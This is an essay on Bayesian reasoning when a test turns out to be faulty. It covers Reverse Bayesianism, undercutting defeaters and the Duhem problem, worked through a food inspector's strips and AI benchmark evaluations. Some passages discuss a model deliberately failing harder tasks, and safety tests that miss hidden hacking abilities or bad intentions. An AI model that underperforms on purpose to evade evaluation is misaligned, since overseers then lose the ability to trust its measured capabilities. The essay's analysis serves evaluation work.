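Reverse Bayesianism keeps the probability ratios among old possibilities unchanged when somebody thinks of a new one. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a rational person can break this rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone points out that they could be planning a surprise party for your birthday. The visit now has an innocent explanation, so an affair becomes less probable relative to a warm friendship, which changes a ratio that Reverse Bayesianism would keep fixed.

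Another example is the speed of light. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether everyone would measure the same speed or whether the result would depend on the observer's motion. Special relativity, which none of them had thought of, implies that everyone gets the same result. Once physicists accepted the theory, they found the first answer more probable relative to the second than before. This example is less clear than the affair, because physicists accepted relativity partly on evidence, so ordinary conditionalization could account for some of the change.

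Both of these are expansions, but refinements can break the rule too. In Steele and Stefánsson's example of tonight's film, you realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller therefore becomes more probable relative to a comedy, even though you have received no new evidence about the film.

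In each case, the new possibility is relevant to how two old ones compare. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in the narrower settings its supporters had in mind. Wenmackers and Romeijn, for example, considered rival theories that exclude one another. But a fault in a test doesn't exclude any hypothesis about the model, because good and bad models can both take a faulty test.

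### Four possibilities for the inspector

The same is true of the food inspector's strips. Her list of three hypotheses (careful kitchen, careless kitchen, bad strips) treats bad strips as an alternative to both kinds of kitchen. But a kitchen tested with bad strips is still either careful or careless, so there are four possibilities.

Suppose that, if she had thought of bad strips before the test, she would have given them a probability of 1%, whatever the kitchen was like. She gives each kind of kitchen a probability of 1/2. The prior of "careful, good strips" is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the prior of "careful, bad strips" is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The priors for a careless kitchen are the same. She multiplies each prior by the probability of five positive strips:

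| Possibility | Prior | Probability of five positives | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, good strips | 0.495 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00000000005 | 0.000000005 |
| Careless, good strips | 0.495 | 0.00032 | 0.0001584 | 0.0156 |
| Careful, bad strips | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.4922 |
| Careless, bad strips | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.4922 |

The products add up to 0.0101584, and dividing each product by this total gives the posteriors. To find the probability of a careful kitchen, she adds the two rows in which the kitchen is careful:

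P(careful) = 0.000000005 + 0.4922 ≈ 0.49

Before she thought of bad strips, the probability of "careful" was about 0.0000003, and "careless" was 3.2 million times as probable. Now "careless" is only 1.03 times as probable (0.5078 / 0.4922). But the ratio between "careless, good strips" and "careful, good strips" is still 3.2 million (0.00032 / 0.0000000001), because they have the same prior.

The change comes from the likelihoods. With bad strips included, the probability of five positives is:

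For a careful kitchen: 0.99 × 0.0000000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0100

For a careless kitchen: 0.99 × 0.00032 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103

Five positives are almost equally probable in both kitchens, because in either one they would most likely come from bad strips. The result therefore provides hardly any evidence about the kitchen, and the inspector is nearly back to even odds. Philosophers call a fault like this an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the link between the evidence and the conclusion without being evidence that the conclusion is false.

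The exact prior for bad strips matters less than one might expect. With a prior of one in a thousand, the probability of a careful kitchen would be 43%. With a prior of one in a million, it would be only 0.3%, but that is still about ten thousand times what it was before, and the ratio would have dropped from 3.2 million to about 320.

The assumption that bad strips are equally probable in both kitchens matters more, because if it is wrong, the fault is itself some evidence about the kitchen. The strips may have picked up salmonella from the kitchen counter, for example. If that has a 1% chance in a careful kitchen and a 3% chance in a careless one, "careless" ends up about three times as probable as "careful".

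To keep the old ratio, the inspector would have to leave the probability of "careful" at 0.0000003. "Careful, bad strips" is part of "careful", so it couldn't be more probable, and since bad strips are equally probable in both kitchens, their total probability couldn't exceed about 0.0000006. She would have to be almost certain that her strips were sound even though every one had just turned positive.

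The ratio rule works better if the inspector applies it to her probabilities from before the test. Thinking of bad strips gives her no reason to change her even odds on the kitchen, so she can keep those odds, extend them to the four possibilities, and then update on the five strips. Schipper distinguishes two readings of Reverse Bayesianism, as a rule for updating beliefs over time and as a consistency condition between beliefs held with less and with more awareness. The consistency condition is reasonable for the inspector's beliefs before the test, but using the rule to update her conclusion after the test gives the wrong answer.

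### Whether "careful" already meant "and the strips work"

A defender of the rule could reply that the inspector's old hypothesis was "careful, and the strips work" rather than "careful" alone, because she calculated 0.0000003 on the assumption that the strips never err. The ratio between that hypothesis and "careless, and the strips work" has stayed at 3.2 million, as the rule requires.

Steele and Stefánsson discuss this defence for their own examples. On this view, "my partner and my friend are having an affair" is a different proposition once you have thought of the party, even though the words are the same. They find this ad hoc. From your point of view, you were wondering about the same affair before and after, and a rule that applies only to redefined propositions is much less interesting.

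The defence is right that the inspector's number depended on working strips, but that doesn't answer her question. She has to decide whether to close the restaurant, so she needs to know whether the kitchen was careful. Knowing how the two kitchens would compare if the strips worked doesn't settle that. Similarly, a company needs to know whether its model is capable, and learning that it probably is, provided the test was sound, isn't enough.

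Another defence is that people who break the rule are only correcting careless reasoning. If you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, you should have expected a simple film from the start. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most, but not all, of what you needed for this inference, because it hadn't occurred to you that a film can be simple in its language. Likewise, it may be fair to blame the inspector for never doubting her strips, but that doesn't give her a reason to keep a ratio that depends on them.

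You can also divide the change into two steps, first becoming aware of the party while keeping all the old ratios, and then learning something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be odd, spontaneous learning. *Unforeseen Evidence* treats the second step as conditionalization, and on that account a refinement agrees with Reverse Bayesianism if and only if the second step rules nothing out.

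The second step works for the engineers but not for the inspector, who has learned nothing since she read the strips. The 2020 version of the rule by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø lets a discovery eliminate old possibilities, but that doesn't help her either, because bad strips eliminate neither kind of kitchen.

### Another tenant and another coin

Even if everyone agreed on what the old claims meant, it might be unclear which ratio to keep. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) imagines that you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

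If all the old ratios stay fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, which leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant. Mahtani shows that restricting the rule to mutually exclusive possibilities doesn't help. "The landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and together cover every case, so both stay at 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, and the other tenant's probability is again zero.

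An earlier version of Steele and Stefánsson's work contained a narrower rule. It keeps the ratio between two old possibilities only if both exclude everything new, or if assuming one of the new possibilities is true would leave their ratio unchanged. This works well in the flat example. "The landlord" and "Bob" both exclude the other tenant, so they stay equally probable, while "a tenant" can become more probable than "the landlord". If the other tenant gets 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each.

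Mahtani then changes the example to the toss of a fair ten-pence coin. You give heads and tails 0.5 each, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you find out that some coins have Stonehenge there. The logical structure is the same as before, with heads in place of the landlord, the lion in place of Bob and Stonehenge in place of the other tenant. The narrower rule therefore keeps heads and the lion equal, which would put heads at 0.4 if Stonehenge gets 0.2. But a new picture on the tails side can't make a fair coin less likely to land heads. The sensible answers are:

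| Example | First possibility | Second possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord, 0.4 | Bob, 0.4 | Other tenant, 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads, 0.5 | Lion, 0.3 | Stonehenge, 0.2 |

Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can give both answers, because the examples differ only in content.

One difference is where the old numbers came from. The 0.5 for tails came from knowing that the coin was fair, whereas the 0.5 for "a tenant" came from counting the people you had thought of. Evaluators deal with both kinds of number. Suppose a company's records show that half the models it has tried were no use for its work, and its engineers blamed weak programming for every failure. If they realise that some of those models could program but ignored instructions, the failures now have two explanations, but the total is still half. Now suppose an evaluator has counted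 only skill and luck as explanations for a pass, and then thinks of leaked answers. The total for "without skill" should rise, because a leak is another way to pass without skill.

Mahtani instead suggests that people have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't conscious of. Suppose the singer shouts a complaint that reveals there is another tenant. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you have often stayed in the flat with two close friends who tell you everything. The difference suggests that you already had some attitude to the possibility. If this attitude was a probability, new evidence can change it by ordinary conditionalization, and becoming aware of the possibility only brings the probability to mind.

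On this account, an evaluator should keep these unspoken opinions as well as the stated ones. Someone who would not have been very surprised to learn that answers had leaked had, in effect, already given leaks a fair probability. It is hard to recover that probability after hearing the news. Mahtani doesn't try to extend the account to radically new concepts, which people may have had no attitude to at all.

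Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's examples by dividing the task into two stages. In awareness revision, a person decides how the new possibilities relate to one another and which of them correspond to the old ones. In belief extension, they then assign probabilities. Roussos reformulates Reverse Bayesianism as a rule for the second stage and shows that it can then deal with cases like Mahtani's. The person chooses how to match old possibilities with new ones, but Roussos proposes doing it conservatively, preserving earlier reasoning that the discovery does not affect.

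In the first stage, the inspector would decide whether her old "careful" corresponds to the new "careful" or to "careful, good strips". If she matches it with "careful, good strips", the ratio rule gives the right result. An evaluator could likewise keep the old probability of "capable" as a probability for "capable, if the test is sound". But the result then depends mostly on the choice made in the first stage, and Roussos calls the proposal partial.

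### Keeping what was true on the old assumptions

A weaker rule might survive the counterexamples. Steele and Stefánsson call it Awareness Rigidity. It keeps old probabilities fixed only on the assumption that the truth lies within the range of possibilities the person had considered before. If T* stands for that old range, described in the new terms, then for any old proposition A:

P_new(A given T*) = P_old(A)

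Suppose you think tonight's film must be a thriller or a comedy, and you give a thriller a probability of 0.6. Then you realise it could also be a drama. Here T* is "thriller or comedy", and your probability for a thriller given T* should still be 0.6. The overall probability of a thriller can fall, because a drama now has some probability too.

A refinement adds nothing outside the old range, so T* covers every possibility. Conditioning on T* then makes no difference, and Awareness Rigidity requires every old probability to stay the same. The cinema owner is a counterexample, and so is the inspector, whose probability for "careful" would have to stay at 0.0000003. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject Awareness Rigidity as a general rule, but they leave open whether a rational person can violate it in an expansion.

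The inspector can rescue something from the idea by conditioning on the assumption behind her calculation:

P(careful given good strips) = 0.00000000005 / (0.00000000005 + 0.0001584) ≈ 0.0000003

This equals her old probability. An evaluator who finds a fault can likewise keep the old conclusion on the condition that the measurement assumption holds. This works because the evaluator can say which assumption the calculation used and because the fault changes nothing else. It isn't a general rule for awareness growth. In the cinema example, you had no assumption about language to go back to, because you hadn't thought about language at all.

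### Whether all new possibilities were already there

de Canson denies that expansion ever happens. In de Canson's example, someone has received a wrapped book and thinks that it could be a novel or a collection of poems. When they later think of short stories, they seem to add a third possibility. But a person who has a probability for a proposition should, on the standard Bayesian view, also have one for its negation. "Neither a novel nor poems" was therefore always among their possibilities, and they have now divided it into "short stories" and "something else".

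De Canson argues that people can sometimes give a probability to "something else" without knowing what it includes, though the usual objection is that nobody can. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that it is neither a novel nor poems. Failing to understand a possibility isn't always the obstacle either, since a person with no training in physics may understand two named theories no better than "some other theory". Similarly, an evaluator who has watched several coding benchmarks fail has evidence that the next one has an unlisted fault, even without any idea what it is.

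De Canson's view also removes the problem of matching old propositions with new ones. "Capable" covers the same situations before and after the evaluator thinks of a leak, but the evaluator can now distinguish some of those situations that used to look alike. So the evaluator should keep the meaning of the old claims fixed, though this doesn't determine their probabilities. De Canson separates how to represent awareness growth from which rules should govern it, and the refinement view answers the first question.

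The inspector's case shows why the second question remains. If "careful" always included kitchens tested with bad strips, then one in ten billion was never a good estimate of the probability of five positives in a careful kitchen. With a 1% chance of bad strips, the right figure was about one in a hundred. Conditionalization uses the likelihoods a person already has and can't correct one that they set too low. The inspector can represent all four possibilities in orthodox Bayesian terms, but she needs a reason other than conditionalization to replace the old number.

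### What the evaluator would have believed from the start

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew looks for such a reason in six arguments for conditionalization. All six support the same rule when a person learns new evidence. Pettigrew finds that they lead to three different answers when a person becomes aware of something without learning any evidence.

Two of the arguments show that a plan to conditionalize has the best expected results, whether one cares about decisions or accuracy. To calculate the expected results of a plan for awareness growth, a person would need probabilities for the ways their awareness might grow, but nobody can assign a probability to a specific possibility they aren't yet aware of. These arguments therefore place no limits on the new probabilities, a result Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

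According to two more arguments, a person's present probabilities must be a weighted average of the ones they might adopt later. This requirement rules out little, because a strange response to one discovery can balance an equally strange response to another. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 1/2 could plan, for no reason, to move to 7/12 after one discovery and 5/12 after another, and still meet the requirement.

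The remaining two use the old probabilities to evaluate the new ones directly. They support Conservatism, which means keeping every old probability, for refinements, but again support nothing for expansions.

Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of 1/3 each. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. You could reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, because you would have done so at the start if you had known about them. "Liberal" would then be twice as probable as "conservative", although the two used to be equally probable.

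The arguments for Conservatism assume that a person still accepts their old probabilities as a standard for judging new ones. Pettigrew argues that becoming aware of a new possibility can undermine that acceptance, typically because the person realises they would have reached different probabilities if they had known of the possibility from the beginning. The effect is usually local. For example, a new idea about Jan's politics gives the person no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left.

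This suggests that evaluators can keep the opinions they would have held if they had known about the fault from the start. If the inspector had known that some strips were bad, she would still have given the kitchen even odds before the test, but she would not have arrived at 0.0000003. Similarly, an evaluator who discovers a leak can keep their opinion of the model from before the test, along with any evidence from its later work, and recalculate only what depended on the score.

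Pettigrew doesn't think that rationality requires people to abandon their old probabilities at any particular point, and treats the question of when they do so as a descriptive one. On this view, a company that likes its model's score could learn of a fault in the test and rationally keep its old probabilities, while a regulator could rationally abandon them. That is a drawback in benchmarking, where people need to agree on what a score is worth.

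There is also an objection based on accuracy. Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of 0.9 to a model being capable in March and 0.5 in April, with no new evidence. Measured by squared error, 0.7 in both months would have been more accurate whether or not the model is capable. The total error would have been 0.18 instead of 0.26 if it is, and 0.98 instead of 1.06 if it isn't. Pettigrew replies that this is no reason to keep the 0.9 in April. The evaluator can no longer change the March figure, and 0.9 is more accurate than 0.5 for April only if the model is capable.

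### What philosophers and economists still dispute

All these accounts allow a ratio to stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to it. Steele and Stefánsson think Reverse Bayesianism describes such cases correctly, and Pettigrew's point about the rhinos is similar. If the inspector assumes her strips were good, none of the accounts gives her a reason to change the ratio of 3.2 million to one between the two kinds of kitchen. The critics agree that she need not keep that ratio once she drops the assumption.

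Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any general rule can replace the old one, because they see no clear line between the beliefs that a new possibility affects and those it doesn't. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, agrees that Reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but thinks it can still be part of a systematic procedure, even where it fails. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson leave some room for planning. They say that unexpected awareness growth can change a person's beliefs radically, but the effects of anticipating it are more predictable and closer to standard Bayesian theory.

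Economists still use the rule, although *Unintended Consequences* (2026) is closer to Pettigrew's view because it allows people to abandon their earlier beliefs after a surprise. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies Reverse Bayesianism to people who learn of new possibilities from someone with an interest in the outcome. The paper notes that the other side may have revealed a possibility for strategic reasons, so it applies the rule only to possibilities that the newly informed person can't rule out after considering those reasons. Evaluators face a similar situation when a company announces a fault in a benchmark on which its rival leads. The announcement may be true, but the company also chose which fault to look for and when to publish it.

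The inspector can't get her 1% for bad strips from any of these accounts. A rough figure is enough in her case, because any chance from 0.1% to 1% gives "careful" a probability between 0.43 and 0.49. With a single positive strip, the choice of figure would matter more. The old calculation would have given "careful" a probability of about 0.05, and a 1% chance of bad strips would raise this only to about 0.09.

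## How far one result should lose its force

A fault in a test that a model passed doesn't by itself justify concluding that the model is bad. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) contrasts undercutting defeaters, such as the food inspector's bad strips, with rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that a belief is false. In his example of undercutting, an object looks red, which gives you a reason to think that it is red. If you then learn that it is under red lights, which make things of other colours look red, you lose that reason. But you haven't gained a reason to think that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red under red light.

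A leak undercuts a pass in the same way. The engineers who chose a model because it passed a coding test gave "capable" a probability of 0.5 before the pass and 0.9 after it. Suppose they learn for certain that the answers had leaked, and that a model that has seen the answers passes with probability 0.9 whether or not it is capable. The likelihood ratio of the pass is now 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and "capable" returns to 0.5. To go below 0.5, the engineers would need a rebutting defeater, such as a failure on a fresh test. If that test had the original pass rates, a failure would lower "capable" from 0.5 to 0.1.

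The engineers would return to whatever prior they started with, so those who started at a sceptical 0.1 would go back to 0.1.

In Pollock's theory, defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the researcher who reported the leak turns out to have examined the wrong model, the pass regains its full force. Pollock treats each conclusion as either defeated or undefeated, but McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, also counts a partial loss of support as defeat. Evaluators need this broader sense because they often can't tell whether a fault affected a particular result.

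### A pass that might come from a leak

Suppose the researcher shows only that the answers were on a public website. The engineers don't know whether their model trained on them. They decide that, before seeing the test result, they should have given a probability of 0.3 that it did, whether or not the model is capable. If it didn't train on the answers, the pass rates are still 0.9 for a capable model and 0.1 for an incapable one. If it did, the pass rate is 0.9 for either.

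P(pass given capable) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.90

P(pass given incapable) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.6 (0.90 / 0.34), and the probability that a model that passes is capable falls from 0.90 to about 0.73. The whole drop comes from the second line, because a leak makes passing common among models that can't program. Even a 0.1 probability of a leak would cut the ratio to 5.

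The pass is also evidence of a leak. Models pass 90% of the time with a leak and 50% of the time without one, so the probability of a leak rises from 0.30 to about 0.44 (0.27 / 0.62). The engineers shouldn't put 0.44 back into the first calculation, because that would count the pass twice and give a probability of 0.67 for "capable" instead of 0.73.

### Updating on the result or on the conclusion

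If someone later confirms the leak, the engineers can update on that too, and their probability for "capable" drops from 0.73 to 0.5. In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that Bayesian updating sometimes can't make this kind of correction.

The difficulty arises when people update on what they took the evidence to show. If you see a red-looking object and conditionalize on "it is red", that claim gets a probability of 1. Conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1, so learning about the red lights afterwards doesn't make you less confident that the object is red. Jeffrey conditionalization, a version of the rule for uncertain evidence, lets you raise the probability of "it is red" to only 0.9. But it leaves every probability conditional on "red" and on "not red" unchanged, which leads to the same problem.

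The table shows why, using the engineers' numbers. The middle column gives the result if the engineers use Jeffrey's rule to set the probability of "capable" directly to 0.9, and the last column gives it if they conditionalize on the pass.

| Possibility | Before the test | Moving "capable" to 0.9 | Conditionalizing on the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, leak | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.218 |
| Capable, no leak | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.508 |
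| Incapable, leak | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.218 |
| Incapable, no leak | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.056 |

Once the leak is confirmed, only the first and third rows remain possible. They are equal in the last column, so the probability of "capable" returns to 0.5. In the middle column, the first row is nine times the third, so the probability stays at 0.9, as if the leak didn't matter.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule where one of its conditions fails. The rule requires the probability of a leak, given an incapable model, to stay at 0.3 after the evidence arrives. But if an incapable model has passed, a leak is the most likely explanation, and that probability should rise to about 0.79. Wagner argues that the rule can handle later defeaters if people apply it to a suitable set of possibilities. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers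 Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem. But Gallow finds Weisberg's argument compelling and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on which theory is true. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which the meaning is the same under every theory.

The dispute is mainly about perception, where it can be hard to say exactly what a person has learned. With a benchmark, the evaluator can conditionalize on a definite event, namely that the script reported a pass. The difficulty returns if a company's files say only "can fix bugs, 90% sure". Someone who hears about the leak a year later can't tell how much of the 90% came from the test, so they can't remove that part.

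### A failure that might come from a broken test

Now suppose there is no leak, but there is a 0.3 probability that the test is broken and rejects everything. A capable model then fails with probability 0.37 (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3) and an incapable one with probability 0.93 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3). The incapable model is now about 2.5 times as likely to fail as the capable one, down from 9 times, so a failure is weaker evidence that a model is incapable.

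A pass is still as strong evidence as it was before, because a test that rejects everything can't produce a pass. Both pass rates fall by 30%, to 0.63 and 0.07, so their ratio is still 9.

| Possible fault | "Capable" after a pass | "Capable" after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 chance of a leak | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 chance that the test rejects everything | 0.90 | 0.28 |

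An evaluator who knows only that a test was faulty can't tell whether a particular result has lost force. That depends on whether the fault makes the result more common among models that lack the trait it is taken to show.

This matters for safety because many safety claims rest on a model failing a test. To show that a model can't break into computer networks, for example, a developer will report that the model failed a hacking test. But if the test is broken, a model that can hack may fail it and look harmless. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds that the model has the ability, and a failure on a sound test would lower that to 10%. If there is a 30% chance that the test is broken, a failure lowers it only to 28%.

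Most of the faults that auditors have found in coding and mathematics benchmarks cause correct work to fail. Models may therefore be better than their scores, which is somewhat reassuring for a company choosing a coding model but more worrying for a regulator who relies on low scores as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

An evaluator can easily check whether a test rejects everything by including a few tasks that the model can certainly do, or by running a correct human solution through the same scoring script. One pass rules this fault out, and a failure then has its ratio of 9 again. The check doesn't detect faults that affect only harder tasks, or a model that fails those tasks on purpose.

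### One fault behind every item

When a test has more than one item, the effect of a possible fault depends on whether it affects each item independently or all of them together. Suppose each item has the original pass rates unless it has leaked, in which case any model passes it with probability 0.9. In one version, each item has an independent 0.3 chance of having leaked, and in the other, there is a single 0.3 chance that the whole test leaked. The table gives the likelihood ratio after a model passes every item.

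| Items passed | No leak possible | Separate leaks | One shared leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 81 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 729 | 19 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 17,000 | 3.3 |

When items leak separately, an evaluator can get evidence as strong as a test with no leaks would give by using about 2.3 times as many items. When the items share a leak, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 3.3, so engineers who started at even odds can't raise their probability for "capable" above 0.77, even with a million items.

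The limit is 1/*f*, where *f* is the probability of the shared fault. Let *A* be the probability that a capable model passes every item on a sound test, and *B* the probability that an incapable one does. Let *C* be the probability that any model passes every item if the fault is present. The likelihood ratio of a perfect record is then:

[(1 − *f*)*A* + *fC*] / [(1 − *f*)*B* + *fC*]

Suppose the fault makes a perfect record at least as probable as real ability does, so *C* is at least *A*. The numerator is then at most *C*. The denominator is at least *fC*, because the term containing *B* can't be negative. The ratio is therefore at most *C* / (*fC*), which is 1/*f*.

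Going from even odds to a probability of 0.99 takes a ratio of 99, so the evaluator would have to be confident that *f* is below about 1%. The same limit applied when the evaluator gave bad intentions a starting probability of 0.5 and reserved 0.001 of it for a fault that hides them. Even a million clean tests could not lower the odds of bad intentions below one in 500, because 0.001 is one five-hundredth of 0.5.

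The limit also applies to failures. If there is a 0.3 probability that one broken piece of software was rejecting every task, no number of failed hacking tasks can lower the probability of a dangerous ability from 0.5 to below 0.23.

A fault that helps only a little doesn't impose this ceiling, because it can't plausibly explain a long perfect record. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test. That is a serious fault if a model scores 40%. But if the evaluator draws ten of the tasks at random, an idle agent has only about one chance in 16,000 of passing them all, while an agent with a 90% pass rate has about one in three.

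Faults in real evaluations are often partly shared. Caban imagines an evaluation that loses 30% of its validity in task generation, 20% in user simulation, and 25% in grading. If the losses are independent, 42% is left (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). He considers this optimistic when all three stages rely on models from one provider, because the models may share biases. Adding graders doesn't solve this, because if the simulated users behave unrealistically, ten graders can still agree perfectly about conversations that no real customer would have.

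### Results that are too good

A long perfect record can be weaker evidence than a short one. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate this for police line-ups. In the experiments they draw on, witnesses picked out the real culprit 52% of the time, and an innocent suspect would be picked by chance about 13% of the time. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are badly run, for example because the suspect is conspicuous, and that witnesses in those line-ups pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then declines towards 50% as more witnesses agree.

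The decline happens because human memory is poor. Ten witnesses would hardly ever all recognise a real culprit, but they might well all pick a man who stands out. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. They also find that some analyses of the tests cryptographers use to check for prime numbers understate the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

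A model that usually passes 90% of items has about a one in 38,000 chance of a perfect score on 100 independent items. If leaked answers make a perfect score likely, such a score is much better evidence of a leak than of skill, and a score of 91 would be better evidence of skill.

Distrusting a perfect score still doesn't count against the model. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, describes a book that purports to transcribe a murderer's therapy sessions. The case follows Freudian theory so exactly that an informed reader stops believing in the transcripts. That reader has lost some evidence for Freud's theory but has no new reason to reject it. Likewise, engineers who come to distrust a perfect score should return to what they thought of the model before the test.

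To get past the ceiling, they need evidence that the leak couldn't have produced, such as the model's six months of good work on the company's own code. If a capable model is nine times as likely as an incapable one to produce such work, the combined ratio is about 24, and the probability that the model is capable rises from 0.73 to 0.96.

### Whether to blame the model or the test

Sometimes the only sign of a fault is a surprising result. A model that has done well everywhere else fails a new test, and the evaluator has to decide whether to revise their opinion of the model or of the test. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A physicist can derive a prediction from a theory only by adding auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the instruments work. If the prediction is false, the theory or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses must be false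 too, but the physicist can't work out which from logic alone.

Dorling's best-known example concerns the moon, which astronomers had found to be speeding up in its orbit. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the effect. In the nineteenth century Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter.

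*Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) sets out Dorling's numbers. Newton's theory has a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary has one of 0.6, independently of each other. If both are true, the observed motion is impossible. If the theory is false and the auxiliary is true, the motion has some tiny probability ε. If the auxiliary is false, the motion has probability 50ε, whether or not the theory is true.

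| Theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Probability of the observed motion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 50ε | 18ε |
| False | True | 0.06 | ε | 0.06ε |
| False | False | 0.04 | 50ε | 2ε |

The products add up to 20.06ε. The theory's share is 18 / 20.06, so its probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.897. The auxiliary's share is 0.06 / 20.06, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

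The theory does not need to start out more probable than the auxiliary to keep most of its probability. When Dorling started the theory at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, they ended at 0.56 and 0.067. The theory is protected because its rivals did just as badly with the moon. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the rivals' total probability belonged to ones that would explain the speeding up. He thought that theories in the social sciences seldom have this protection, because a plausible rival can usually explain the embarrassing result.

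The claim that a model is capable doesn't have it either. Its rival is "incapable", which explains a failed test perfectly well. Strevens offered a Bayesian treatment in 2001 that suits this situation better. He isolates the effect of learning just that the main hypothesis and the auxiliary aren't both true. If the two are independent to begin with, then:

P(capable given not both) = P(capable) × P(test unsound) / [1 − P(capable) × P(test sound)]

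Suppose that a capable model always passes a sound test, and that every other combination of model and test produces a failure. The model's developer starts with a probability of 0.9 that the model is capable and 0.6 that the test is sound. After a failure, these fall to 0.78 (0.36 / 0.46) and 0.13 (0.06 / 0.46), so the developer mostly blames the test. The benchmark's maker starts with 0.6 for the model and 0.9 for the test, and ends with 0.13 and 0.78. Their disagreement about each has grown from 0.3 to 0.65, although both applied the rule correctly.

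Mayo objects that a Bayesian can reconstruct any assignment of blame by choosing suitable degrees of belief, and that doing so does not show which assignment is right. In Dorling's example, swapping the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis in both the priors and the likelihoods reverses which one is blamed. In the benchmark example, swapping the priors is enough.

Some Bayesians concede part of this. Mayo quotes Earman, who called Dorling's approach a "highly qualified success" and valued it as a way of representing the problem. Hartmann (2024), who considers Bayesianism a progressive research programme, doubts that Dorling's reconstruction would have impressed Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who dismissed Bayesian accounts of the history of science. Gershman (2019) uses the same framework to explain why people hold on to theories after contrary evidence, which psychologists often regard as a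 flaw in reasoning. The framework explains why the developer and the benchmark's maker disagree, but it doesn't tell a customer reading their statements which of them is right.

Mayo's answer is to test the auxiliary separately. When one set of photographs from the 1919 eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction, physicists argued about whether heat had distorted a mirror. Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, blamed the mirror, but the others gave his belief no weight. They relied on an analysis of the data that pointed to the distortion. Mayo also thinks Dorling's 0.003 is stronger than the evidence supports. An unexplained motion of the moon may show that astronomers can't rule out tidal friction, but positive evidence that tidal friction is responsible has to come from elsewhere.

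An evaluator can follow this advice and still use Bayes' rule. Suppose an independent engineer inspects the test using a method that reports a fault in 95% of unsound tests and 5% of sound ones. The inspection doesn't involve the model, so neither party's opinion of the model affects it.

| | Developer: "capable" | Developer: "sound" | Maker: "capable" | Maker: "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
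| After the failure | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| If the inspection then finds a fault | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| If it finds none | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the engineer finds a fault, both parties think the test is probably unsound, and each returns most of the way to their earlier opinion of the model. If the engineer finds none, even the developer should conclude that the model is probably incapable. Evaluators can also check the 95% and 5% figures by trying the inspection on tests already known to be good or bad, but they can't check anyone's priors this way.

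## When the tested model causes the failure

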